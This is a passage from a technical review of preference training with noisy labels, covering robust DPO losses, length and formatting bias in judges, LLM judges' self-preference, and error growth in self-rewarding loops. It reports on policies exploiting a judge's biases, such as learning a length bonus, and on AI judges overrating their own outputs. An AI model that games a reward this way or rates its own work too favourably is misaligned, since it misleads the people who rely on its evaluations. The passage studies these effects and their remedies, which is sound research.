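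On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones, which reduces the effective flip rate to about 10%. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups. PACMR-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO is modest in most settings. On summaries at 20%, their scores differ by 0.03, while changing one confidence threshold moved PACMR-DPO's score by up to 0.13. A version trained with clean labels did about as well as the version trained without them, so the consistency test seems to be an adequate substitute for clean labels.

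A flipped pair is still informative if one can work out that it is flipped. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each pair as correct, flipped or tied, and estimate which from the policy's margin $m$. They subtract the running average of the margins and divide by their standard deviation to get $z$, then calculate three weights:

$$q_{\text{correct}}\propto \pi_c\,e^{z/\tau},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto \pi_f\,e^{-z/\tau},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto \pi_t\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}$$

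Here $\pi_c$, $\pi_f$ and $\pi_t$ are starting weights, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the weights respond. If the starting weights are equal and $\tau=\tau'=1$, a pair whose margin is 1.5 standard deviations below average gets 91% of its weight on "flip". The loss mixes $\ell(m)$, the reversed loss $\ell(-m)$ and a term that discourages any large margin, in proportion to the three weights. Training starts as ordinary DPO and adds the correction later, applying it more strongly to pairs with a clear result. Without these precautions, the average win rate against DPO over four test sets fell from 59.0% to 48.9%.

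PLC-DPO doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate, but it tends to overestimate how many labels are flipped. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, about 27% of the total weight went to "flip", and when they flipped 30%, 47% of the weight went there. Natural errors in the data account for some of this. The excess also arises because $z$ is relative to the average, so even a perfectly labelled data set has pairs with a negative $z$. With 20% of the labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

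The researchers also measured win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO on data with no added flips. These are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Vicuna, a set of 80 questions:

| Loss | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

ROPO, an earlier method, alternates between a noise-tolerant loss and filtering. With only 80 questions, the sampling error is more than five points, so PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO is uncertain, but its lead over Dr. DPO is large. Vicuna was also PLC-DPO's best test set for this model. Without added label flips, PLC-DPO won 66.9% on Vicuna and 42.5% on MT-Bench. The comparison includes a loss named rDPO, but the paper cites a different, length-regularised loss for it, so that result may not be evidence about the debiased loss.

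### Errors that follow a feature

Every method so far relies on wrong labels being scattered, so that what the policy has learned about quality overall can outweigh them. The errors of a judge that favours long responses are not scattered, because they consistently favour the longer response. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 50 of 100 pairs, and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong.

| | Wrong labels where the better response is longer (50 pairs) | Wrong labels where it is shorter (50 pairs) | Pairs in which the longer response is chosen |
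|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge favours length | 2 | 18 | 66 |

The flip rate is 20% in both rows. With random errors, the longer response is chosen in exactly half of the pairs, so a policy can learn nothing about length from the labels. With the biased judge, the longer response is chosen in two thirds of the pairs, so a policy can lower its loss by preferring longer responses as well as better ones.

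According to the stopping formula, learning from the biased judge stops at a margin of $\ln(48/2)=3.18$ where the better response is longer and $\ln(32/18)=0.58$ where it is shorter. A policy that adds a quality bonus of 1.88 and a length bonus of 1.30 matches both margins, so it prefers the longer of two equally good responses by 1.30. With random errors, the quality bonus is 1.39 and the length bonus is zero.

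More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the length bonus more precise. The robust losses don't remove the bonus either. Label smoothing at the correct rate of 0.2 shrinks the quality bonus to 0.79 and the length bonus to 0.45, leaving length more than half as important as quality. The debiased loss makes the policy favour length even more strongly, because it assumes that 20% of the labels are wrong everywhere. Where the better response is longer, only 4% are wrong, so the loss overcorrects and pushes the margin between the two responses up without limit. Where the better response is shorter, 36% are wrong, and the margin stops growing at 1.01.

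Using the policy's own margins to correct labels can also make them worse. Once the policy has learned the length bonus, the 32 correct labels for a shorter response have below-average margins. With equal starting weights and $\tau=\tau'=1$, PLC-DPO's formula puts 61% of their weight on "flip". Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors. This is a particular concern in a self-rewarding loop, where the policy also assigned the labels.

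In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested the effect by planting a bias. They ended each UltraFeedback response with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated annotators then chose between responses, with a moderate average preference for women's names and for names associated with Black people. Before DPO, the policy used each kind of name about half the time. After DPO, the probability of a woman's name was 0.96 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the probability of a name associated with Black people was 0.99 for both.

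Group-DRO, a distributionally robust method that gives more weight to the groups of annotators whose labels the policy fits worst, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. Reweighting the groups cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

They prove that the labels alone can't reveal it either. If all annotators have a bias $c$ towards an attribute, their choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of unbiased annotators in a world where the attribute adds $c$ to quality. Someone has to decide that the attribute shouldn't count. BA-DPO then adds a term for it to the loss:

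$$-\log\sigma(m+\theta\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts $\theta$ along with the policy, so the loss can explain the biased choices through $\theta$ while the policy stays neutral. In the example with 100 pairs, $\theta$ could take up the whole length bonus of 1.30 and leave the quality bonus at 1.88. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the names. A single $\theta$ worked as well as separate ones for each annotator, so the method should also suit a developer with only one judge.

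A similar bias appears in real labels. Training with DPO on 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators made answers 96 tokens longer with the small model and 68 tokens longer with Llama. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Geng and colleagues found that training on their pairs produced answers about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o relabelled the pairs than when the larger model's response was always preferred. They suspect the cause was GPT-4o's preference for long responses.

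Like length, formatting can mislead in this way. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs labelled by which model wrote each response. In data from two Olmo 2 models whose responses differed little in length, a simple classifier could tell the responses apart using only formatting, such as bold text and headings, and DPO on those pairs gave poor results. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for one feature can shift the problem to another. Ferrara and colleagues saw this with R-DPO, a loss that penalises length. At its published strength, it cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting from 58% to 70%.

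Another remedy is to balance the data, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does when training models on facts. Suppose a third of the pairs contain one factually better response, and in the rest the two responses are equally factual but differ in style in the same way. The method labels the second group in the reverse direction and gives each of those pairs a weight of one half, so the average difference in style is zero. This works only if the difference in style is the same in both groups.

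A developer can check for such errors with little more than the gold-labelled sample already needed to estimate $e$. In the example with 100 pairs, the error rate is 4% where the better response is longer and 36% where it is shorter. Overall accuracy does not reveal this difference, because it is 80% with either judge.

### Tests on real labelling errors

Gao and colleagues, Im and Li, and Qu and colleagues all used formulas to add errors to the labels, so their results mainly apply to random noise. Robust losses did less well in the few tests that used a labeller's own mistakes.

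Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The task was to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that decides which women health workers should call. GPT-4o-mini compared 9,500 pairs ten times each, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the results. With only the judge's own errors, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the training data, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. Flipping 30% of the labels at random reversed the order, with DPO at 45.0%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and DPO-PRO at 63.9%. It is hard to see why more noise should nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so the experiment may just be very variable. GPT-4o-mini also judged the final comparison, which would hide any bias it had passed on to the trained models.

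PLC-DPO did better on real errors. With UltraFeedback's original labels, which come from GPT-4's scores, and no added flips, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.7% of comparisons against DPO across three models and seven test sets. ROPO won 59.6%, and no other robust loss exceeded 50.2%. A single reward model judged most of these tests.

Galatolo and Beloucif provide the most detailed test, although they labelled pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rather than a judge. They trained the probe on 500 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, where it agreed with the human labels 57% to 62% of the time, and then had it label 50,000 pairs for DPO. For four of five models, the policy trained on the probe's labels did better than one trained on the 500 human labels. It fell behind once the other policy had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. Im and Li's formula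 gives a similar figure. With a flip rate of 40%, 50,000 pairs are equivalent to about $50{,}000\times0.2^2=2{,}000$ clean ones. The match may be partly luck, since the probe's errors were probably not random.

Label smoothing helped in this experiment, unlike in Qu and colleagues' tests. With Qwen 3 0.6B, raising it from 0 to 0.4 increased the policy's combined win and tie rate from 37% to 67.2% against a policy trained on 50,000 human labels. Most of the gain came from ties, which rose from 20% to 42.6%, while wins rose from 17% to 24.6%. The smallest model was also prone to degenerate outputs, so smoothing may have helped mainly by preventing damage.

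IPO appeared to tolerate the probe's errors best, but its run with human labels seems to have gone wrong. With Qwen 3 14B, the IPO policy trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on human labels in about 85% of comparisons, a surprisingly large win for the worse labels. IPO also came last in five of Qu and colleagues' six tests, which compared it with DPO rather than with another IPO model.

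## When a judge favours its own writing

Authorship, like length, can bias a judge's scores. If a judge rates its own outputs too highly, the resulting label errors all favour those outputs.

### Measuring the bias

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 prompts. It picks its own answer for 70 prompts, while the gold labels mark its answer as better for 60. The judge's self-preference bias is the difference, 10 percentage points.

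A judge that picks its own answer in 70 of the 100 cases can make few or many labelling errors. If it picks its own answer in 55 of the 60 cases where that answer is better and 15 of the 40 where it is worse, 20 labels are wrong. If it does so in 48 of the 60 and 22 of the 40, 34 labels are wrong. The bias is 10 points either way, because wrongly rejecting its own answer offsets wrongly choosing it. Many studies therefore also report *harmful self-preference*, which is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. This is 38% for the first judge and 55% for the second.

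Without a gold label, a judge's high rate of picking its own answers does not establish bias, since a model with better answers should prefer them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority vote of three other models as the gold label and compared several judges' answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 500 open-ended prompts. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used reading-comprehension questions with an answer key. The last row of the table comes from Mahbub and Feng, and the other rows come from *Beyond the Surface*.

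| Judge | Judge picks its own answer | Gold label favours that answer | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 66% | 7 |

QwQ-32B picks its own responses far more often than the other judges here pick theirs, but it has almost no bias. With 500 prompts, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance.

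Errors in the gold label distort the measured bias. In a check on 100 pairs, human annotators agreed with the three models' vote on 74. Random errors move the rate at which the gold label favours a model's answers towards 50%. If a model's answers are better 90% of the time and the gold label is wrong on one pair in ten, the gold label favours them only 82% of the time, so a perfectly accurate judge appears to have a bias of 8 points.

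Weak models can also appear biased towards their own answers because they guess when judging. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If its answers should win 10% of the time, its measured bias is 40 percentage points, even with no preference for itself. *Beyond the Surface* reports a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. It concludes that larger models are less biased, but guessing alone would produce the same pattern.

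### Separating bias from difficulty

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers, so they didn't need gold labels from other models. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, and accuracy was measured on pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer, it was right 97% of the time.

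But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still picked its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one in 90 of 100 pairs where only one answer is right. If it picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in eight of the other ten, 92% of its votes for itself are justified, yet it misses eight of its ten mistakes. Harmful self-preference generally rose with a model's ability, although the trend was weak for programming.

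That rate still includes mistakes unrelated to authorship. A model that got a question wrong probably judges any answer to that question less reliably. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took prompts on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and found other models' answers that were also worse than the reference. The judge then compared its own answer and the other models' answers with the reference. If a judge gives its own bad answer a 40% chance of being better than the reference and another model's bad answer 35%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

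The control reverses the trend with size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval prompts:

| Size of judge | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Probability of picking another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
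| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge picks bad answers about half the time, whoever wrote them. The largest makes far fewer mistakes, but it is more than twice as likely to accept a bad answer if it wrote the answer itself. Larger judges can therefore appear either less or more biased in sound data, depending on whether the measure includes guessing.

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine data sets. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. That percentage is a share of the rate at which judges pick their own worse answers, which any fallible judge sometimes does. The average also includes judges whose excess over the control was negative. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the excess was still 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and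 23 for Llama-3.3-70B, though each figure rests on fewer than 60 questions.

One weakness of the control is that two answers can both lose to the reference without being equally bad. Stricter matching, such as using only answers with the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, gave similar but noisier results.

### Equal answers and checklists

Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare only answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders. The researchers measured how often each model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, the rate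 at which it picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat picked its own response in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three had scores close to zero.

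The subtraction corrects only for position bias and can't remove general preferences in style, although that is its purpose. Either answer in a pair by two other models could serve as the given answer, so the baseline averages half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts. If a judge favours long answers and also writes long ones, the method counts its preference for length as self-preference. Claude's negative result could likewise mean that it favours a style unlike its own. Whether the bias comes from style or self-preference may not matter much for picking pairs, because the judge mislabels the same pairs either way.

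In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges are fairer when they check specific requirements instead of forming an overall opinion. They used twelve judges and requirements that a program could verify, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

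On instruction-following, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be conclusive. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. The problem is smaller than that ratio suggests, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all tests, and a ratio can be large when both error rates are small. But harder code doesn't fully explain the ratio. Among solutions of similar difficulty, it was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and it was zero in the easiest one.

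The bias can also change overall scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written checklists, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high out of 100, relative to a panel of five judges and after correction for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers 10.9 points too high, while Gemma 3 12B scored its own 2.1 points too low. Checklists reduced the bias compared with choosing between two answers, but scoring each answer as a whole reduced it about as much.

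### Recognition, familiarity and shared beliefs

Two papers from 2024 proposed the main explanations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that judges that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, which they would have been likely to write themselves. A judge's own answers usually have low perplexity, so under this explanation it could favour them without recognising them, and it would also favour low-perplexity text by other models.

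The control for difficulty weakens the evidence from summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that part of the 2024 work with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both judges were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick a worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. This suggests that the summaries were a poor test for the bias, though it doesn't refute the link with recognition.

Mahbub and Feng found that when a judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63. They then made recognition harder by having another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and more often picked the competitor's correct answer. On these cases, accuracy rose from 27% to 34% for Mistral Small and from 61% to 64% for GLM-4.5-Air. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original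 and edited answers, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

The result fits familiarity equally well, because an unexpected synonym also raises the perplexity of the judge's own text. In a further experiment, meant to remove all differences in style, each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. The researchers attribute this to shared belief, meaning that a judge prefers the answer whose conclusion matches its own when the wording no longer differs. That explains why the preference persisted but not why it increased. Perhaps a judge argues less convincingly when rewriting a conclusion that it judges to be wrong.

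Belief doesn't fully explain the bias either. When the researchers attached the judge's own reasoning to the competitor's correct answer, the three stronger judges became more willing to pick it. In the control for difficulty, matching answers by their wrong conclusion had little effect on the excess. Wording and belief probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select prewritten sentences so that judges could not favour their own wording. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, thirty times over, and then all ten rated every selection on a seven-point scale. Seven judges rated their own selections higher on average than those of other models, mostly because some models chose better. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own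 selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After adjusting for selection quality and judge severity, and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.003 points.

They take this as evidence against familiarity, because each model's selections had a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, five times the rate of chance. But familiarity in the 2024 sense concerns the probability of a text, and here every model used the same sentences. The experiment shows that judges don't favour their own choices when the text isn't in their own wording, as one would expect if wording causes the bias.

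Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised the judge's score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. The real author made no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. In a smaller test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores. A developer can avoid this part of the bias simply by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

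### How the bias enters the pairs

In a mixed-source pool, self-preference can decide which model's response is chosen. Suppose each pair has one response by the judge and one by another model of equal ability. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge measures it exactly but adds 0.5 to its own responses. The judge then picks its own response in 64% of pairs instead of 50%. In the additional 14%, its response was worse by less than 0.5, so the flip rate is 14% and every flip favours the judge's response.

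The effect of these flips on the policy depends on which model is the judge. If the policy judges itself, its own responses are chosen too often, so it keeps its habits and learns less from the other model. If the judge is a third model that also contributed responses, the policy picks up the judge's style along with whatever quality the pairs convey. A minimum margin of more than 0.5 would remove all of these flips, but the judge's own responses would still be overrepresented among the chosen ones, because the bonus also helps them reach the margin.

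In a same-source pool, such as that of a self-rewarding loop, giving every candidate the same bonus affects the choice only if it pushes several scores to the top of the scale and creates ties. Otherwise, self-preference affects the choice only if the judge favours what the model most typically writes. For example, if the judge adds 0.8 points for typical wording and 0.2 for unusual wording, it will rank a typical answer above an unusual one that is better by 0.5 points. DPO then makes typical answers even more likely. The version of self-rewarding that scores answers by their log-probability is the extreme case, because it measures only typicality.

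Shared belief can work in the same way. If five of a model's eight answers to a mathematics problem contain the same mistake, the model may well accept that mistake as correct when it judges them. The experiments on self-preference don't measure either effect, since they compare the judge's answers with those of other models. Their bias figures therefore can't simply be applied to a self-rewarding loop.

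### Related judges and students

A judge can also favour the outputs of models trained on synthetic data that the judge generated. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage* in their paper of that name, which Pombal and colleagues summarise as showing the effect. Familiarity and shared belief would both predict it, since the student has learned to write and reason somewhat like its teacher.

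Self-preference matters in preference training because developers often use one strong model for several tasks. Suppose a model writes the answers for a policy's SFT stage and then judges a pool of responses from the policy and other models. Even though the pool contains none of the judge's own answers, the judge may prefer the policy's responses because they resemble its own. If the same model also runs the final evaluation, it may favour the policy's responses again for the same reason, and the developer will overestimate how much the policy has improved.

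Pombal and colleagues found that judges also tended to overrate other models from their own family when the requirements were objective. On HealthBench, some Gemma judges favoured other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep the judge's own responses out of the pool, which leaves one fewer source of candidates. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a whole model family for judging, but adds that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping data. Before choosing a model as the judge, a developer also has to check whether the policy or any other source in the pool learned from that model.

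Replacing a judge to remove self-preference bias can do more harm than the bias itself. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a test in which an external reward model, rather than the model itself, scored the responses for the first round of training. The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 24.63% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.85% for the policy trained on its own judgments. The 3.2-point gap is only about one and a half times its sampling error, but the result is plausible. All the candidates came from one model, so there was little self-preference to remove, and an outside judge has weaknesses of its own.

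Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own writing. On instruction-following, Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained. The quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than the variety of families did. A panel of five requires at least five times as many judgments as one judge. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed also reduced the bias, which suggests that a panel could be used with fewer judgments, by running it only on a sample to find which criteria are unreliable and should be left out.

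Rewriting the responses hides some of the cues to who wrote them. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an attractive or a humorous style. The attractive style lowered bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The humorous style lowered it from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing two words is less intrusive, but its effect on overall accuracy varied across the nine judges Mahbub and Feng tested, from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, which has the largest bias in the table above.

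Rewriting takes one more model call per response, and a careless rewrite can add or remove errors. The developer can use the rewritten versions only for the judge's scoring and still build the training pair from the original responses.

Judging each quality of an answer separately makes it harder for a familiar style to influence the whole verdict. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. For four judges that strongly preferred their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The reduction was 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. The judges remained about as good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones, but their judgments were longer and took more compute.

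Studies conflict on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference, most of all in models trained to reason at length. With the control for difficulty, the benefit became inconsistent, and the bias tended to rise for Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation sometimes slightly increased the bias. All of these results would fit if reasoning helps a judge find mistakes in general, which would lower the rate of harmful self-preference without making the judge any fairer to other models.

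### Steering the judge's activations

A more direct approach is to change the judge's internal activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models as gold judges. They built a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the activations at one layer. They computed it either by taking the average difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts, or by adjusting it step by step until the judge changed its biased verdicts.

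Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes for the judge's own summary. A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference reversed none of them, and fine-tuning the judge with DPO reversed 49%. But the vectors also reversed many correct verdicts.

The judge from the first example makes 20 mistakes on 100 pairs. It wrongly picks its own response 15 times and wrongly rejects it 5 times. In the 80 pairs it gets right, it picks its own response 55 times and the other response 25 times. The last column of the next table applies the measured rates to this judge, assuming it still makes 5 wrong rejections.

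| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the other answer reversed | Wrong labels per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 21 |
| Adjusted vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 44 |
| Average difference, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 59 |
| Average difference, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 62 |

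All three vectors would more than double the number of wrong labels, and the two that use the average difference would be less accurate than a coin toss. Those two mostly make the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not it is better. DPO corrects about as many labels as it spoils in this example, so it would help a judge with more unjustified votes for itself and harm one with fewer. Steering also requires access to the model's weights. The experiment tested only one judge on one kind of task, and other strengths or layers may work better, but the evidence so far doesn't support using such vectors to label pairs.

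### Effects on trained models

The experiments that measure self-preference examine only the judge's verdicts and don't train a policy on the pairs that a biased judge picks. Pombal and colleagues expect the bias to make training plateau and degenerate sooner when judges supply the reward, but they leave testing this to future work.

Evidence from training is indirect. In experiments by He and colleagues, mixed pairs worked much less well when the policy's own response was always the chosen one. A judge with total self-preference would produce those same pairs, so the bias can do serious harm in the extreme case. Real judges are far from that extreme. With a bias of 10 points, the policy's response is chosen 60% of the time instead of 50% when the two sources are equally good, which may do little harm in training. The Meta-Rewarding comparison also measures trained policies, but its judges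 differed in more than self-preference, so it can't isolate that effect.

A cleaner experiment would take one pool of responses from two models of similar ability and have each model label all the pairs. Training the same policy once on each set of labels would show whether its style moves towards that of the model that supplied them. A third run with gold labels would show how much the bias lowers performance. People or an unrelated judge would need to do the final evaluation, since either of the two models might give a higher score to the policy that had learned to write like it.

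## Repeated rounds and how to check them

Labels stay fixed during a single round of preference training, but in a self-rewarding loop the trained model writes and labels the next round's candidates. Wrong labels in one round can therefore make both its responses and its judgments worse in the next.

Small biases also add up, because each round usually takes the previous round's model as its new reference. In the earlier example of a judge that favours length, training stopped once longer responses had gained a bonus of 1.30. Each round measures this bonus relative to its new reference, so three rounds that each train to the limit add a total bonus of 3.90, even though the judge is no more biased than before.

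### How errors grow between rounds

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this growth by adding errors on purpose. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a safety data set and judged its own answers as safe or unsafe, with GPT-5's verdicts as gold labels. Before training, 89.9% of the answers were safe. The researchers flipped a share of the model's correct verdicts and trained for three rounds:

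| Correct verdicts flipped | Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in safe answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 |

A control run kept the original model as the judge throughout. With 15% of correct verdicts flipped, the share of safe answers fell by about half a point in the first round of both runs. Over the next two rounds, it fell by another 12.8 points when the model judged itself and by 0.1 points when the original model was the judge. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the policy.

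Freezing the judge made the policy only slightly worse in this experiment. Without added errors, the policy reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% when it judged itself. The gap may be larger over more rounds, since J-Zero's frozen judge stopped helping after three rounds.

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B agreed with GPT-5 only 71.8% of the time at the start, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% even with no added errors. It improved only after the researchers corrected enough of its verdicts to raise agreement to about 80%. Both models needed roughly the same level of agreement, but they are related and were tested on one task, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

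Agreement on single answers can also be misleading. When 89.9% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with GPT-5 89.9% of the time, which is better than Llama-3.1-8B did. The smaller model may have ended up calling nearly everything safe, since its final agreement (44.4%) almost equalled its share of safe answers (45.4%). A gold set of pairs avoids this problem because a judge that approves of everything can't pick the better response.

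### Chosen and rejected responses grow alike

Judging gets harder in later rounds, even for a judge that stays equally accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over four rounds of self-rewarding. The policy's worst responses had improved along with its best ones.

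They argue that this weakens training. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The part in square brackets sets the direction of the update. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two responses, the size of that part is at most $K\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$, where $K$ is finite but depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the two gradients cancel and the policy has less to learn from.

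This doesn't prove that training stops. Common optimizers such as Adam divide their steps by the recent size of the gradients, which offsets much of an overall decrease in gradient size. In the researchers' own experiment, the ordinary loop's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also kept rising over the four rounds, from 13.3% to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%.

Label errors may be the more serious consequence. If the true gap between two responses equals one standard deviation of the error in their score difference, the judge ranks them wrongly 16% of the time. If the gap is one ninth as large, the error rate rises to 46%.

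Wang and colleagues' remedy takes rejected responses from the past and chosen ones from the future. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial SFT model each write seven responses to every prompt. The current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
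4. The future model writes seven more responses, and the current model scores them. If the best of them beats the chosen response, it replaces it.
5. DPO on the updated pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Because each round includes two DPO runs, the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of the ordinary loop. That equalises the training but not the sampling. If the ordinary loop also draws seven responses per prompt, the new method writes and scores half again as many in total. The final results were:

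| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: ordinary | Temporal | Arena-Hard: ordinary | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
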